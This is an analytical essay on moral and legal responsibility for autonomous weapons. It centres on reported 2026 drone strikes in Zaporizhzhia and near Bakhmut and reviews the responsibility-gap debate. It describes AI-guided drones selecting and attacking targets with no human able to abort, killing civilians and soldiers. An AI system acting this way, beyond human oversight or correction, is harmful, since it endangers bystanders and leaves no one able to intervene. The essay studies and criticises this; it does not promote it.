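# Responsibility, trust and loyalty when military machines act on their own

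## What it means for a military machine to act on its own

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have for decades used weapons that steer themselves and weapons that home in on a target a person has picked. Software that picks the target is newer, and it has reached the battlefield in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The practical questions are what commanders hand over to such machines and how well the machines perform. There are also moral and legal questions about who is responsible when one of these weapons kills the wrong people, what it would mean for a soldier to trust one, and whether anything like loyalty can hold between people and machines. Two attacks that became public in the summer of 2026 provide concrete examples.

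### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). On 24 August The New York Times reported that no person had been steering the drone. The newspaper's sources were Ukrainian air-defence officers, drone specialists and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

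The drone was a Molniya ("lightning"), a mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft shaped much like a model aeroplane. It flew in a group of roughly six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the newspaper's findings. The Molniyas that investigators examined carried video cameras but had no antennas that an operator could have used to communicate with them. Investigators found a Jetson Orin inside, a small computer costing a few hundred dollars that the American chip company Nvidia makes for robotics and machine vision. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs. It denied selling the part in Russia but acknowledged that resellers stock it widely.

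The module was not encrypted, so the investigators could read its contents. They found terrain images, which the drone could use to hold its course without an outside signal, and code that showed which categories of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. From this they worked out that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software was to find an object of a known category in the camera picture, probably a propane tank, and steer into it. On the approach, however, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The three deaths therefore resulted from a flying error on the way to the target rather than from misidentifying the target.

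The missing antennas, the radio silence and the code together make a strong case that no one was in contact with the drone, but all of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. An earlier report, sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026), offers some support. Published two days after the strike, it described Ukrainian units intercepting Molniyas that flew autonomously over the same region in late June, and said preliminary data linked them to Russia's 50th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade, "Varyag". That report is also a Ukrainian account, though it predates the publicity about the deaths.

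Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, made the broader claim that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted "without a human in the loop". Bondar's claim is safer, since soldiers may have died in the same way unobserved.

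### The test near Bakhmut

Ukrainian forces may have gone further two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) traces the disclosure to an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a games entrepreneur who now makes drones, published in New Scientist magazine on 10 June 2026. Kokhanovskyy described a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* reports that the crew launched the drones towards the front and then switched them to an onboard AI mode, which searched a defined area and flew at the targets it found. After the switch, the crew had no video feed or other connection to the drones.

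Kokhanovskyy called this setting "Terminator mode". Pilots later flew drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company has not repeated the trial.

The evidence here is much thinner, consisting only of the word of one man who sells drones. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and no outside investigator has published an examination of the hardware. The article also points out that a weapon that works without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it very hard to check whether an attack was lawful and easy to deny a violation. Investigators know as much as they do about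 Zaporizhzhia largely because some of the drones failed to explode and their computers were not locked.

### What the operators handed over

To delegate authority is to let a person or machine decide on one's behalf within set limits. An attack involves several decisions that an operator can delegate separately. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches the target through an onboard camera and can adjust the course until impact (Krikunenko, 2026, *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack*). With "last-mile" homing, the operator picks the target and software flies the final stretch. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) makes a comparison with this kind of homing to show what was new about the Molniya.

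| Decision | Piloted FPV drone | Last-mile homing | Zaporizhzhia drone | Bakhmut drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the attack | Pilot | Operator | Operators, before launch | Operators, before the switch to AI mode |
| Category of target | Pilot | Operator | People, in advance, through the software's training and programming | People, in advance, and very broadly: anything found in the area |
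| Particular object | Pilot | Operator | Software | Software |
| Moment of attack | Pilot | Software, once the operator has chosen | Software | Software |
| Power to abort | Pilot, until impact | Operator, while a link lasts | Nobody after launch | Nobody after the switch |

In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the place and the category of target, and the software chose the specific object and the timing. Different people may have made the two human choices. The crew that launched the drone may not have trained its software, and might have known little about how reliably it distinguished propane tanks from other objects. As far as anyone has reported, neither the crew nor the software could abort the attack once the drone had left the ground.

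Near Bakhmut, the operators chose the area and when to make the switch, and left almost everything else to the machine. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. That permission is much broader than one to hit fuel tanks at a named petrol station, but its breadth matters less than who is likely to be within reach. A crude instruction can be tolerable on a stretch of front line that only soldiers occupy, while in a city even a narrow one endangers anyone near the tank or under the flight path.

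Nobody can delegate a permission they do not have. Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of attacking a person, although officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. If the prohibition already applied in 2024, either someone granted an exemption for the test or the crew gave the drones authority that the crew itself lacked, and the drones would have flown the same way in either case.

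### Approving, supervising and standing aside

Writers commonly distinguish three degrees of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only after a person approves each attack. With a human "on the loop", it attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With the human "out of the loop", no one can approve or stop its attacks once it is active. Both the Zaporizhzhia drone and the Bakhmut swarm belong in the last group. In current American practice, according to Small Wars Journal, AI detects and ranks targets but a person makes the final decision, in line with a Defense Department directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

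These labels describe an arrangement at a given moment, and the same aircraft can move between them. The Bakhmut quadcopters did so at the flick of a switch. An enemy can also force the change by jamming a drone's link, because its supervisor can then no longer supervise it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once jamming begins, only the instructions people gave before launch remain relevant to liability. A software update can also change which label applies to a whole fleet, with no visible change to the machines. Even with a working link, the power to stop an attack helps little if the supervisor has only two seconds to use it or doesn't know what the weapon is about to hit.

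The number of machines in an attack and the distances involved are poor signs of autonomy. In June 2025 Ukraine sent roughly 100 small drones against Russian airbases spread over several time zones. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) points out that each drone reportedly had its own pilot, though the attack looks like that of a self-directing swarm.

The definition of an autonomous weapon system is also unclear at the margins, and the July strike is a borderline case. The drone probably qualifies even if its operators designated the petrol station, because no person picked the object it was to destroy, and a petrol station contains many things besides propane tanks. The reports do not settle whether they designated it. The Insider reports that the operators directed the drone to a specific station, while Militarnyi reports that they designated "an area or target". Someone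 who wanted to exclude the drone from a ban would start by arguing that people selected the target and the software selected only an aim point, but that argument is not available for the Bakhmut drones.

The step from earlier weapons was not especially long. Smith observes that existing drones could already navigate alone, keep going under jamming and complete a strike once a person had chosen the target. The new systems also choose the target, the one decision that had been left to a person.

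### Two kinds of autonomy

"Machines are making decisions to strike," Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, told The New York Times. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a decision. The drones had operational autonomy, meaning they could carry out a task without step-by-step human input. Their software compared a camera image with what it had learned about certain objects and turned the result into steering commands. In that sense, it determined something that no person had.

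Moral autonomy is the ability to choose and answer for one's own goals and reasons, and most accounts of blame require it. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Molniya had any. It did not choose the goal of destroying propane tanks and could not have rejected it. It could not consider whether the people below the apartment building were a reason to turn away, or afterwards explain itself or feel regret. A conscript under orders has far less operational freedom than this drone in some respects, since he may have to ask permission to fire, but he can refuse, and others can demand his reasons.

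Unpredictability can make the difference harder to see. Castellanos-Jankiewicz stresses that machine-learning systems may exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, so no one can fully predict their choices. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to judge an attack in advance, but it does not bring a machine closer to moral autonomy, because a machine can surprise its designers without being able to justify what it did. The failure in Zaporizhzhia, where an aircraft flew into a building, was more mundane.

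### Four senses of "responsible"

People who ask who was responsible for the three deaths may be asking any of several questions, and the answers differ.

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it contributed to it. The drone is causally responsible, and so are the crew that launched it, the programmers and, less directly, whoever resold the Nvidia module. Causal responsibility does not require a mind, so a storm can be causally responsible for a flood. Saying that the drone was responsible is correct if it means only that the drone contributed to the outcome.

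Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Minaiev was responsible in this sense for the petrol station's safety, although he did nothing to bring the drone there. On the Russian side, the officer who ordered the launch had a duty to consider what was around the target, and someone on the development team was presumably supposed to check that the aircraft could get over an apartment block. If the attribution to the Varyag brigade is correct, some of these roles belong to identifiable people, even though the reports name only the unit.

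Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise. It depends on what a person knew and could have done, which rules out the drone. The crew is a harder case. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is correct, but blame does not always require an intention to kill. Anyone who sends an explosive at fuel tanks in a city can foresee that bystanders may die, and choosing a weapon that nobody can recall adds to the risk. If the investigators' account is right, the people who planned the strike seem at least reckless, even if they did not foresee that the drone would hit that particular wall. Other cases could be less clear, and some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons will produce a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does serious harm and no one can fairly be held responsible.

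Legal responsibility is liability under a rule that a court or similar body can apply, and it does not always coincide with blame. International criminal law requires intent connected to a specific attack, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a commander would be unlikely to face prosecution for a system that kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. The same attack could still breach the duty to verify targets under humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. A planner may therefore deserve blame but never stand trial, and a state may owe reparation for a breach even if no individual is guilty. Accountability is a related but separate concept. It means having to explain an outcome and bear sanctions or pay compensation for it.

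The questions of blame are less obvious in the Bakhmut test, because enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets. But an instruction to kill everything in an area would have covered a medic or a soldier trying to surrender, and no one could have intervened. The crew took a defensible risk if they had good reason to think that no such person was there; otherwise they were just lucky, which does little to excuse them.

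### Trust and loyalty

A crew that launches a drone with no link relies on software it can no longer correct. Reliance means acting on a machine's output regardless of how one feels about the machine. Trust usually implies something more, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can properly be trusted. Kokhanovskyy sounded very confident when he said "we know everything will be dead", though he was describing a single test.

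Loyalty is a lasting commitment to a person, group or cause that holds even when keeping it requires sacrifice. Soldiers may come to feel loyal to machines they work beside, and those who command armed machines may want something that functions like loyalty from them. A drone without an antenna can provide only a very poor version of this, because it cannot receive new orders and will carry out its last one even if the officer who gave it has changed his mind.

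## The argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible

If the planners of the Zaporizhzhia strike were reckless, there is someone to blame for it. The argument for a responsibility gap concerns harder cases, in which everyone took reasonable care and an autonomous weapon still did something that would be a crime if a soldier did it. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), introduced the term for civilian machines that learn. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons and concluded that armies should not use them. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, still counts Sparrow's version among the most popular arguments of principle against autonomous weapons. Put together, the two run roughly as follows:

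1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what was going to happen.
2. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its programmers can control or predict what it does. At some point it becomes unfair to blame them for a wrongful killing.
3. The same goes for the officer who ordered its use.
4. It makes no sense to blame the weapon, because nobody can punish it.
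5. So when such a weapon kills wrongfully and nobody was negligent, there is no one whom it is fair to hold responsible.
6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon whose nature typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.
7. So it is wrong to fight with sufficiently autonomous weapons.

The first five lines are an argument that there is a responsibility gap. The claim that this gap is a reason not to use the weapon appears only in line 6, and someone could agree that the gap exists but reject that claim.

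### Machines that learn

Matthias holds that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, this divides responsibility fairly neatly between manufacturer and user. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, in a manual or by common understanding, and whoever uses it as described takes over both control and responsibility. For example, a person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

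Learning machines upset this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover was acting on what it had learned on Mars. He gives a similar example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors, so an error need not mean that anyone built it badly. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

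The argument relies partly on the weapon continuing to learn and partly on nobody being able to read a neural network's knowledge directly. A weapon can have one of these features without the other. Nothing in the reports on the Molniya suggests that it kept learning in flight. Its developers may not have been able to explain its choices, but they could have tested the same software that flew.

### The surrendering soldiers

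Sparrow's example is an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly and bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing will frighten onlookers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

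The programmers are obvious candidates for blame, but only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. A system that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither encouraged nor foresaw. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

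Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when a shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks this works for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But once a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and Sparrow thinks it is then unfair to hold the officer responsible. He thinks putting the machine on trial is no better, because it cannot suffer.

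Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to explain how something can be too independent for its commander to be held responsible for its actions, yet unable to bear that responsibility itself. Children can make a wide range of decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. But children do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects military robots to reach a similar state, too independent for their commanders to fully control but not capable of bearing responsibility, and to remain there for the foreseeable future.

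Sparrow's claim that someone must be responsible belongs to just war theory, which concerns when and how it is permissible to fight. He says that minimal respect for an enemy requires someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill, or be capable of bearing it. Without that, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". Sparrow argues that if an army announced in advance that the commanding officer would answer for whatever the machine does, this would only move the unfairness from the dead to the officer.

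### Does unpredictability remove control?

A person can be unable to predict an outcome and still know how likely it is. A man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger cannot predict whether it will fire, and nobody would excuse him for that reason. An officer who knows that a weapon misidentifies one target in fifty cannot tell which target it will get wrong, but can still decide whether and where the risk is worth taking. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote, arguing that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, that does not guarantee against errors. This is true, but blame does not require a guarantee, since surgeons and gunners never have one and can still be blamed.

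*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that a commander whose weapon kills the wrong person had a choice about whether to activate it, so the control condition still holds. Wood (2024) holds that in almost all cases some human will be "ultimately and obviously responsible" for the decision to deploy and its consequences. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, also rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether harm occurs. MacIntosh (2017) adds that morality and law have long dealt with people who act through agents they do not directly control, although the limits of current robots may make it irresponsible to deputise one.

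These writers are right that a commander keeps control of the launch, but that doesn't make the commander to blame for everything afterwards. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, point out that people who go on holiday know they might be mugged, and are not responsible if it happens. The example is imperfect, since the traveller mainly risks himself, but it shows that knowing about a danger is not enough for blame. Taking the risk must also have been unreasonable. The start-button reply therefore covers harm that follows a reckless launch, but leaves open who is responsible when the launch was careful.

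The same limit applies to the best-known answer to the child-soldier comparison. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) hold that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children they abducted and armed in central Africa. They argue that it is negligent to give dangerous tools to someone who lacks the competence to use them, just as it is to give a learner driver the keys and walk away. That seems correct, but the reply works because arming children is always negligent, whereas deploying a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do might not be.

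Sparrow's argument needs the machine to have something close to moral autonomy, or the connection to the commander isn't broken. He leaves open how a machine could have that, and he grants that existing weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The Molniya and the Bakhmut drones had only operational autonomy. Even if they were hard to predict, the officer would still be responsible by Sparrow's own reasoning.

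Part of the argument holds. Suppose a drone with a small, known error rate bombs surrendering soldiers. Its commander may deserve some blame for taking the risk, but much less than someone who ordered a massacre. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) describes the same shortfall among manufacturers and programmers, whose blame is weak to begin with and then spreads across a large team. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the gap for today's AI agents as a difficulty in blaming any one individual. This is a weaker claim than saying nobody is to blame, because many people can each be a little at fault.

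*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and proves that accountability is impossible in collectives of humans and AI agents that meet certain formal conditions. The proof applies to a weapon only if the weapon and the people around it meet those conditions, and a single drone carrying out one launch order may be too simple to meet them.

### Blaming and punishing the machine

An army could lock up a robot, damage it or destroy it. Sparrow argues that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in such a way that people would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending it in a soldier's place.

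The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing robots without supposing that they feel anything. It is about future robots that work among people and therefore have to respond to criticism. Such a robot would need what the essay calls "machine guilt", an internal state that registers that it did wrong and how seriously, and that changes how it acts next time. Blame is partly meant to tell wrongdoers that they did wrong and get them to acknowledge it, and a robot with machine guilt could take in that message and report that it had changed. Soldiers could also disable the robot in a way that expressed condemnation. The essay argues that if punishing people is justified because it educates offenders or restores trust, then treating robots this way is justified too, and is less morally troubling because the robot feels no pain. It concedes that this may not strictly count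 as punishment.

People do seem willing to blame robots. The essay describes a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged an item-finding game and wrongly insisted that players had found only five items, too few to win. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the players held Robovie accountable to some degree, while none said the same of a vending machine. But Robovie was not acting on its own, because the experimenters were secretly operating it. Danaher cites studies in which people blamed a robot less when it explained what it was doing or looked less human, neither of which should make a difference. He worries that companies could exploit these habits by designing robots that draw blame away from their makers.

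The weakness in the case for punishing robots is that engineers can correct a machine without condemning it. The Gradient's essay admits that engineers could build robots that revise themselves as soon as someone reports an error. If that works equally well, disabling the robot does nothing more to correct it and mainly sends a message to onlookers. Punishing a person is also supposed to address the offender, who can understand the punishment as deserved. Sparrow denies that child soldiers can understand this, and a machine that only registers an error and adjusts seems no more able to. Someone who thinks that understanding a wrong means registering it and changing accordingly will disagree, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle the matter. It is also unclear which aircraft to punish when a whole fleet runs the same software. The essay's argument does not cover current weapons,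 for which its author thinks it is enough to ask whether the risk is reasonable.

### From a gap to a ban

Even if some killings leave nobody to blame, an army might still be entitled to use the weapon. Champagne argues in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that anyone who admits a responsibility gap has admitted a problem. That is plausible, but the existence of a problem does not by itself show that the weapon should be prohibited. Sparrow himself accepts that war produces accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that make such cases normal.

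Simpson and Müller base their defence on ordinary accidents. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, and the two philosophers call the degree of reliability it ought to have its "tolerance level". If a bridge marked for five tons collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if the bridge falls in a flood of a kind that comes once in 300 years, and a stronger bridge would have used money that people needed for other things, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

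For some products, we can tell whether a failure is tolerable only from the overall failure rate. If the permitted rate of hallucinations from mefloquine, a malaria drug, is, say, one in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations do not settle whether the drug is acceptable. The company may owe that patient compensation even though it did nothing wrong in selling the drug.

On Simpson and Müller's account, regulators would decide how reliably a weapon must spare non-combatants, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only in the conditions the standard covers. Anyone who fell short would be to blame for the resulting deaths. In their example, a weapon that met the standard might still attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame. They therefore accept that there can be a gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapon impermissible.

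Unlike the bridge's users, who benefit from it, civilians seem to gain nothing from an enemy's new drones. Simpson and Müller answer this objection by imagining a population of 20 million, adapting an example from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
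| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million | 11 |
| G | Zero for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the sake of everyone else. G is unequal too, but it leaves nobody worse off. H would be fairer than G with the same number of deaths, but Simpson and Müller think nothing like it is possible in war, because robots remove the risk to the soldiers they replace but cannot remove it for the civilians on the other side. Using robots resembles G as long as those civilians are safer than they would be if only humans fought. Simpson and Müller would therefore regulate robots rather than ban them, requiring that a civilian's risk of unjust death from a force that includes robots be lower than from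 an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible.

Using a human soldier as the baseline assumes that the attack would have happened anyway. The Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia had no operator link for the defenders to jam, and without autonomous targeting Russia might have made fewer such attacks, or none. In that case the people near the petrol station faced an additional risk, much like the unlucky million under policy F. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons could make states too likely to go to war, and they present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. Measuring *r*₂ also requires records of many attacks, and a weapon without a data link may leave none.

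Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke argue, against a related proposal, that a low error rate cannot turn a wrong into an accident. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is no less to blame when he does wrong. The Gradient's essay makes the same objection to Simpson and Müller with the example of an unusually well-trained battalion, which could satisfy both conditions even though any member who committed a war crime would still deserve punishment. Both objections are right about people, but they apply to a machine only if it can do wrong rather than just malfunction, and nothing known about current weapons suggests that they can. The bridge is a better comparison for those weapons, and the main moral question is whether the risk was acceptable.

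Sparrow's appeal to respect could survive this, since a low error rate is not the same as respect. But artillery crews often don't know whom they are killing either. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later version of his argument, contends that the contrast between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Sparrow could accept part of that, because he thinks anti-personnel mines fail his test too. Simpson and Müller expect robots to become so familiar that being killed by one will no longer seem disrespectful. This is less convincing than their argument about risk, because people can also get used to things that are wrong.

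### Blame, legal accountability and what victims are owed

Writers use "responsibility gap" for several kinds of gap, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. In a tolerable failure of the kind Simpson and Müller describe, nobody deserves blame, so no reform could or should provide someone to blame.

Legal accountability does not have to depend on blame. Civil courts often ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm, which is hard to show when a machine learns. Danaher points out that legislators can remove that requirement through strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, or can pay victims from an insurance fund. Criminal punishment is harder to extend because it usually depends on what the accused intended or knew. *Principles into Practice* quotes the British government's position that there is "no gap in the application" of humanitarian law to autonomy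 in weapons. That position concerns which rules apply and leaves open whether anyone is to blame.

Someone may also be clearly to blame and still not be held accountable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses AI agents that keep operating after their owner has died, or whose owner hides behind shell companies. It proposes that states find ways to hold the agent itself or an associated entity accountable, so that a government has somewhere to intervene whether or not the agent is a fit target of blame. When The Irish Times (2023) interviewed Matthias, he also described an obstacle that has more to do with power than philosophy. He said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

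Danaher's "retribution gap" is the gap between people's desire to punish and the absence of anyone who deserves punishment. He is writing about everyday robots and sets military cases aside, but the psychology he describes should apply there too. He cites evidence that punishment exists in all human societies, that people will make sacrifices to punish others, and that they care more about giving wrongdoers what they deserve than about deterrence. When a robot does serious harm, they will look for a culprit. Danaher concedes that no guilty person escapes punishment in such a case, but he worries that the public will find a scapegoat or lose confidence in a legal system that gives them nobody to punish.

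There are signs of this already. Kraaijeveld (2019) recounts in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Kraaijeveld does not think the anger justifies punishing anyone. He argues that anger evolved because punishing wrongdoers had useful effects, so it is poor evidence that punishment is right regardless of its effects. He suggests that people should learn to restrain the desire to punish, as they try to restrain implicit biases.

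Bereaved families may want something besides punishment. Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know why their relatives died, including who was responsible and that person's reasons. An investigation can provide some of this even when nobody deserves blame. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia have provided part of it, but the reports do not name the officer who ordered the launch or explain why anyone thought the petrol station was worth the danger to people nearby. Somebody on the Russian side presumably knows both, and the drone's autonomy is not what keeps the families from finding out.

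## Commanders, operators, designers and institutions as bearers of responsibility

The officer who ordered the launch against Zaporizhzhia was only one of the people who could have prevented the three deaths there. Others planned the route, prepared the drone, wrote its software or decided that a brigade should have such a weapon. Each of them could blame somebody else, and philosophers have argued for holding nearly all of them responsible.

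### Commanders and the risks they take

Himmelreich bases his case for holding commanders responsible on a definition of control. An officer controls whether something happens if there is an order the officer can give such that:

1. it would happen if the officer gave the order, in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. it would not happen if the officer did not give the order, again in all relevantly similar situations.

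An officer who sends a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound at a set time meets both conditions. Suppose instead that the officer orders the drone to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and that the drone, out of contact, mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighters and bombs them. In many similar situations it would have found someone else or nobody. The officer therefore did not control whether these particular soldiers died, but did control whether an armed drone that might bomb someone was over the region. Himmelreich calls this a "probabilistic outcome", and he thinks responsibility requires no more control than that.

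Himmelreich supports this with a case much like the revolver with one loaded chamber, in which a killer has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. Because the killer has bad intentions and a careful commander does not, Himmelreich adds a second case. The head of a mountain rescue team orders an attempt to save an injured climber, knowing it is dangerous, and the climber and one rescuer die. The leader may have decided correctly but still has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being answerable and counts it as a kind of responsibility even when there is no blame. It applies to the careful launches that the start-button reply left open. A commander who took a reasonable risk with an autonomous weapon may deserve no blame but still owe the victims' families an explanation of why the risk seemed worth taking.

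The argument raises a problem, which Himmelreich sets out as three claims that cannot all be true: the commander did not control this particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for this particular bombing. Other philosophers resolve the conflict by loosening the definition of control or by allowing people to be responsible for things that were partly luck. Himmelreich gives up the third claim, so on his view the commander is responsible for taking the risk but not for the bombing itself. If one commander launched all six or so of the drones that flew on 6 July, and each was equally dangerous, that commander is as responsible for a drone that hurt nobody as for the one that killed three people. The families would probably disagree, and most people blame a drunk driver who kills someone more than one who gets home safely. Philosophers call this the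 problem of moral luck and have long disagreed about whether such judgments are right.

Himmelreich restricts his claim to commanders who had a real option not to deploy the weapon, and for whom holding back carried no risk of harm. Decisions in war are often harder, because holding back a drone may expose one's own troops. He also assumes, as an idealisation, that no two officers at the same level have overlapping areas of command. Without that assumption, his second condition implies that an officer lacked control if a colleague would have launched the same drones anyway, because the people of Zaporizhzhia would have been in danger whatever the officer did. Taken as a requirement for responsibility, the condition would excuse almost anyone in an army large enough to replace them, yet nobody excuses a soldier for shooting a prisoner on the ground that another soldier would have done it.

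To be responsible, a commander also has to know enough about the weapon. Himmelreich thinks this condition is easy to meet, because anyone can foresee that weapons make mistakes, and because armies test new weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. That is true of armies that test their weapons and pass on the results. An officer who receives drones with new software and no failure rate knows much less. Ignorance is a poor excuse for using such drones over a city, where the officer had good reason to ask how often they fail, but a better one if the developers gave false assurances.

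### Accepting the blame in advance

Sparrow objected that it would be unfair to hold officers responsible for a machine's decisions. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) try to remove the unfairness through consent. They propose that someone of high standing, such as a president or a general, accept "blank check" responsibility before the weapons go into use, publicly agreeing to take the blame, punishment and praise for whatever the machines do. The signatory would have to sign freely, knowing that the machines could behave immorally. Soldiers lower down could record whether they were willing to accept part of the responsibility. If nobody was willing to sign, the army should not use the weapons.

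Champagne and Tonkens take as their model the captain of a ship, who takes the blame for the officers under him as part of the job, even where nothing he did led to their actions. They admit that blaming someone who has no causal connection to a wrong is usually scapegoating, but they think it isn't when that person has given informed consent.

Consent does create some obligations. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the bank money if the friend defaults, despite having done nothing wrong. In the same way, a general who signed could owe an explanation, a resignation or compensation. But nobody thinks worse of the guarantor for the default. A father who falsely confesses to his daughter's crime volunteers for her punishment, and a court that believes him still convicts the wrong person. Blame depends on what people did, what they knew and what they could have avoided, and a signature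 doesn't change any of these. Signing may be reckless if the general had reason to think the weapon dangerous, but the general would then deserve blame for letting the army use it, whether or not there was a document.

Champagne and Tonkens anticipate part of this objection. They reply that we can hold a person responsible for an act without insisting on a causal link between the two. Yet they also write that only those who deserve punishment should receive it, and a promise does not seem to make someone deserve punishment for an act he neither committed nor could have prevented. Their proposal is more convincing as a way of securing accountability. An officer who will lose his post if the weapon kills wrongly has a strong reason to ask how well it was tested, and if every general refused to sign, the public would have reason to doubt the weapon.

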